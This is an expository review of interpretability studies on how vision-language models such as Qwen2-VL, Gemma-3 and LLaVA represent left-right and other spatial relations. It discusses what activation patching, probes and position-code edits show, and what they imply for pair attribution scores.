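In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) chose inputs so that different kinds of copied information lead to different answers. In one example, the original image has a red square on the left and a blue one on the right, and the question asks for the colour to the left of the middle square. The counterfactual image has other colours, and its question asks for the colour to the right, which is black. The researchers copy only the last token's state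 from the counterfactual run into the original run. If the answer stays "red", the copied state had no effect. If it becomes "blue", the state carried the position "third", which the model then looked up in the original image. If it becomes "black", the state carried the colour itself.

In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying had no effect up to layer 19. At layers 20 to 22 it changed the answer to "blue", and from layer 23 onward it changed the answer to "black". The model therefore identifies which position the question refers to before it retrieves the colour.

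Unlike removal-based pair scores, this test keeps every object in the scene, keeps the question valid, and needs no baseline. However, it requires a suitable counterfactual for every input, and the researcher has to guess which tokens to copy. The result is usually an average over many inputs, not a ranking of the pairs in one image. A negative result is also ambiguous because other tokens may hold the same information.

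### Order information in the background

To find out where the position "third" comes from, Cui, Prakash and colleagues trained probes on the vision encoder's output. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal state. These probes predicted whether an image token belonged to the left, middle or right object, and they were almost perfect on new images. They also labelled background tokens in vertical strips, so the tokens above and below the left object were labelled "left".

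A probe shows only that the information is present, so Cui, Prakash and colleagues next replaced the left and right sides of the original image with those of a counterfactual. The copied squares had the same colours as the ones they replaced, so only the order differed. Replacing just the squares' tokens did not reliably change Qwen2-VL-7B's answer. When they also replaced the background strips, the answer switched to the square on the other side.

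The second intervention replaces many more tokens than the first. The image has 12 by 12 tokens, each square covers four of them, and each strip is four tokens wide. If the strips run the full height of the image, the first intervention replaces 8 of the 144 tokens and the second replaces 96. The result shows that the squares' own tokens are not enough, but not how much the nearby background contributes by itself. Replacing the strips but not the squares would test that.

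The strips may also depend less on the objects than they appear to. Gemma-3-4B adds a position code to each patch before the encoder's first layer, and its strips are already present at that point. The patches have not yet exchanged any information, so a background token labelled "left" can only encode its own column. In Qwen2-VL-7B, by contrast, the strips form over the first five to ten layers.

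There is better evidence that the objects' own tokens encode relative order. The researchers shifted the row of squares so that the same place in the image held the rightmost square in one layout and the leftmost in the other. A probe trained on both layouts could tell the two cases apart, which it could not have done from the square's coordinates alone.

To test what the language model can do without order information from the encoder, Cui, Prakash and colleagues replaced each square's image tokens with tokens from an image of that square alone in the middle. They replaced the background tokens with those from an empty image. The table shows accuracy before and after these replacements. Guessing among the three items would give 33%.

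| Model | Coloured squares | Coloured shapes | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% → 60% | 100% → 62% | 100% → 43% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% → 62% | 100% → 51% | 96% → 19% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98% → 57% | 99% → 64% | 99% → 54% |
| Pixtral-12B | 55% → 41% | 55% → 78% | 63% → 42% |

Most of the accuracies stay above 33%, so the language model can partly reconstruct the order. The 19% is well below chance, which suggests the intervention destroyed more than the order in that case. In this altered setting, copying the squares' tokens alone did change Qwen2-VL-7B's answer in layers 11 to 20, so the language model had evidently built its own order information in those tokens.

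Pixtral seems to work this way even with intact images. Copying whole strips changed its answers only in layers 8 to 17, the same layers in which copying the objects' tokens worked after the removal. So whether an object's own tokens carry the relation depends on the model.

Photographs don't allow such clean counterfactuals, so the researchers instead amplified the order signal by adding the probes' directions to all the image tokens. On COCO photographs, using the best strength for each question, this corrected 40% of Gemma's errors and 55% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, against 10% and 13% for random directions. With a strength chosen on other questions, it corrected 9 of 41 left-right errors for Gemma, against 7 for random directions, and 10 of 31 for Qwen2-VL-2B, against 5. The evidence was much stronger on photographs stitched together from What'sUp, a collection with controlled arrangements of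 objects, where the same procedure corrected 58% of Gemma's errors, against 13% for random directions. Since the method changes every image token, it doesn't test whether the background matters more than the objects.

### Locations and roles at the words of the question

Song and colleagues traced information from the image to the question in LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B. They used questions such as "Is the blue square to the left or right of the green triangle?" The blue square is the target, the object to locate, and the green triangle is the reference. Swapping either the objects' positions in the image or their roles in the question reverses the correct answer.

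When the objects exchanged places, copying image tokens worked in the early to middle layers, copying the words that name the two objects worked in the middle layers, and copying the last token worked in the late layers.

Copying image tokens had no effect when the objects exchanged roles, because in these models the image comes before the question and each token receives information only from earlier tokens. The image tokens are therefore identical whichever object is the target. They can contain general facts about the layout, but the comparison needed to answer the question has to happen at later tokens. A Relation Network, by contrast, can already use the question when it compares two regions.

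Song and colleagues also measured how often copying image tokens from the swapped scene changed the answer. The table shows averages over all layers, including late ones where image tokens no longer matter.

| Image tokens copied | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL3.5 | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.9% | 69.1% | 51.2% |
| The two objects and their strips | 34.0% | 11.6% | 5.1% |

As in the experiments on Qwen2-VL-7B, intervening on the objects' boxes alone worked poorly, and intervening on strips worked better. But the strips had much less effect than the full set of image tokens, whereas in Qwen2-VL-7B they were enough to switch the answer. The studies used different models and layouts, and two strips that cover two thirds of an image are close to the full set.

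The evidence for a pair is much stronger at the words of the question. Song and colleagues computed a "location ID" for each location, such as "left", by taking the states of the words that named objects there, subtracting what was typical of each object, and averaging the results. They then swapped the location IDs of the target and the reference without changing the image or the question. At the best layer, the swap switched the model's preference to the opposite answer in 75% of cases for LLaVA, 94% for InternVL and 88% for Pixtral. Random directions of the same size and location IDs with shuffled labels had much weaker effects.

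The model also has to keep track of which object is the target. Song and colleagues compared the model's internal state at an object's name when the object was the target and when it wasn't, using two phrasings so that word order couldn't explain the difference. They used the average difference as a role direction. Removing this direction from the two names reduced the preference for the correct answer more than removing random directions did. Strengthening it on What'sUp photographs raised the share of questions that the models answered correctly in both role assignments, from 70.6% to 73.9% for LLaVA and from 69.1% to 72.3% for Pixtral. The gains are small, but the direction was estimated only on synthetic scenes.

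A symmetric pair score doesn't show which object has which role in the relation. "Is the square left of the circle?" and "Is the circle left of the square?" can produce the same top pair, although their correct answers are opposite.

### A comparison without an interaction

Song and colleagues track the comparison inside a model by subtracting the reference object's state from the target object's and measuring the difference along the left-right axis. They don't show that the model itself does this subtraction, but if it does, interaction scores could miss the comparison completely.

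Suppose the question is whether the green square is left of the orange circle, and the logit of "left" is the circle's horizontal position minus the square's. The square starts at pixel 20 and the circle at 33.

| Change | Logit of "left" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 − 20 = 13 | Left |
| Square moves to 40 | 33 − 40 = −7 | Right |
| Circle moves to 60 | 60 − 20 = 40 | Left |
| Both move | 60 − 40 = 20 | Left |

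The difference of differences for the logit is 20 − (−7) − 40 + 13 = 0, because moving the square by 20 pixels always lowers the logit by 20. If we instead score the answers as 1 for "left" and 0 for "right", the difference of differences is 1 − 0 − 1 + 1 = 1. This model compares the two positions correctly every time, yet its logit contains no interaction between them. Using the logit avoids false interactions from the softmax, but here it would miss a real comparison.

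### Changing the positions and keeping the pixels

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, changed the position code instead of copying states. A vision encoder processes every patch in nearly the same way and uses this code to track each patch's row and column. The researchers mirrored the code's columns, giving the leftmost patch the position of the rightmost, and left every pixel unchanged. They then compared the answers with those for a flipped image.

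They used 383 left-right questions from the benchmark CV-Bench. The first two rows of the table cover all of them. The other rows cover only questions that the model answered correctly for both the original image and the flipped one. The row on up-down questions uses a separate set.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as for the flipped image, nothing changed | 8.6% | 6.3% | 19.8% |
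| Same answer as for the flipped image, encoder columns mirrored | 93.2% | 89.6% | 84.3% |
| Left-right answers changed by mirroring the encoder's columns | 95.4% | 93.9% | 88.5% |
| Up-down answers changed by the same edit | 5.1% | 3.1% | 7.8% |
| Left-right answers changed by mirroring columns in the language model | 0.3% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

The language model has its own position codes, but mirroring them changed almost nothing. This edit barely alters the computation in Qwen2.5-VL, so the InternVL3 result is more informative. Most left-right answers evidently depend on positions from the encoder, as Cui, Prakash and colleagues also concluded.

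With two possible answers, though, any disturbance that changes an answer produces the "flipped" one. Cui, Yang and colleagues therefore also shuffled the columns at random and located the two objects in about 60% of the images. Shuffles that kept the objects in the same order still changed 17% to 44% of the answers in the three models, which must be due to disruption or to a change in the objects' absolute positions. Shuffles that reversed the order changed the answers more often, by 26 to 31 percentage points. This difference is the study's best evidence that the answers depend on the objects' relative positions.

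A model that only checks which half of the image the target is in, without using the reference, could show the same difference, and the researchers did not separate the two explanations. Their error analysis makes this a real concern, because in three models 64% to 93% of wrong answers about left and right or up and down stayed the same when the target and the reference swapped roles in the question. A picture that highlights both objects could make such an answer look as if it came from comparing them.

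Mirroring the encoder's columns also changes more than left and right, just as covering an object changes more than whether it is present. On counting questions, the mirroring lowered the accuracy of two Qwen2.5-VL models by 16 and 18 points, while flipping the image itself made no difference.

The two studies differ on how well the language model can replace missing position information. When Cui, Yang and colleagues removed the column code from the encoder, left-right accuracy fell to between 48% and 50%, which is chance for two options. In the experiments with squares, the Qwen2-VL and Gemma models were still about 60% accurate, well above the 33% expected by chance. Three squares on an empty background may be easier to put in order than objects in photographs. The language model may contribute something even on CV-Bench. Among the few questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B still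 answered correctly for both the original and the flipped image, mirroring the positions and the order of the image tokens in the language model changed about 30% of the answers.

### Editing objects, attributes and relations

*V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) goes beyond left and right to include actions such as riding and holding. It uses 12,647 yes/no questions about photographs from GQA. For "Is the person riding the horse?", a language model proposes replacing "riding" with another action, such as "feeding", and an image editor redraws only the region concerned. Other edits replace an object or change an attribute, such as colour.

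The researchers kept the cases in which LLaVA-1.5 or InstructBLIP answered correctly for the original photograph and incorrectly for the edited one. They then copied states from the original run into the edited run and measured how much the logit of the correct answer recovered. Information about objects mattered mostly in layers 5 to 10, and information about attributes and relations in layers 9 to 15. In later layers, the models relied mainly on the question text, which fits the progression Song and colleagues found.

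Wang and colleagues also looked for attention heads that matter for each type of question. A head is one of the attention mechanisms that run in parallel within a layer. They tested each head by replacing its output with the average of the other heads in the same layer. The table shows accuracy on relation questions after they disabled ten heads.

| Heads disabled | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
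| None | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| Ten random heads | 83.0% | 89.5% |
| The ten most helpful heads | 79.8% | 77.8% |
| The ten most harmful heads | 88.9% | 94.5% |

Disabling the ten most helpful heads lowered scores by only one to two points on questions about whether an object is present. The most helpful heads for relations were also mostly different from those for objects and attributes. This suggests that the models use some separate components for relations. Disabling the relation heads and then asking about objects would test this more directly.

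The helpful heads mostly attended to the objects in question, while the harmful ones often attended to distracting background. This may still be consistent with the finding that the background carries useful order information, because attention weights don't show what information a head passes on, and a token on an object can contain information about the wider scene. Actions may also depend more on the objects' own regions than left and right do. For example, "riding" is visible where the person and the horse meet. The edit redraws that region, so it changes the objects' appearance as well as their relation, whereas exchanging two squares changes only the layout.

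### What this means for masking two objects

How these findings affect removal-based pair scores depends on where we mask. If we cover two objects in the image, the encoder runs without them, so any traces they would have left in background tokens disappear too. The score then includes the effect of those traces, but it can't show which route the information took. The covered patches also keep their position codes, and the score still depends on the choice of baseline.

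Wang and colleagues measured how much masking disturbs the rest of the representation by comparing the encoder's overall features for the original and changed photographs, where a similarity of 1 means no change. Similarity was between 0.42 and 0.68 for masking on three types of question, and between 0.85 and 0.92 for their local edits. A mask can therefore damage much more than the relation. Exchanging two objects, or editing one of them, is a better test when the image allows it.

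Masking or scoring the encoder's output has the opposite problem, because background tokens still carry information about the objects. Suppose information about each object's location is spread evenly over its own strip of 48 tokens, and the model multiplies the two strips' totals. Each object's box covers four tokens. Of the 48 × 48 = 2,304 token pairs that link the strips, 4 × 4 = 16 link the boxes, so these get 0.7% of the total pair score. Adding up only their scores would make the relation look irrelevant. Scoring whole strips would recover the relation, but a strip can contain other objects, so the result would no longer identify a pair.

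For vision-language models, the two object names in the question may be a better pair to explain than the image tokens. Swapping the names' location IDs reversed the model's preference in most cases, and the names also carry the objects' roles, which the image tokens do not. A pair score for the names could start from their states in the middle layers, where the interventions worked. The score would still have to pass the test on the model that subtracts one position from the other, since that model's logit contains no interaction.

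All four studies cover a narrow set of cases. The most precise experiments use two or three objects at fixed places and mostly test left, right, above and below. None includes questions about the closest or furthest object, which require comparing it with every other object, and Wang and colleagues excluded questions about three or more objects. The experiments that copy states also use only inputs that the model answers correctly, so their findings apply better to correct answers than to mistakes.

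None of the four papers compares its interventions with pair attributions for the same images, though the existing material would allow it. One could compute the pair scores before and after each swap of location IDs that reverses an answer. A faithful score for the two names should change along with the answer, and it should change much less when a random direction of the same size leaves the answer unchanged.
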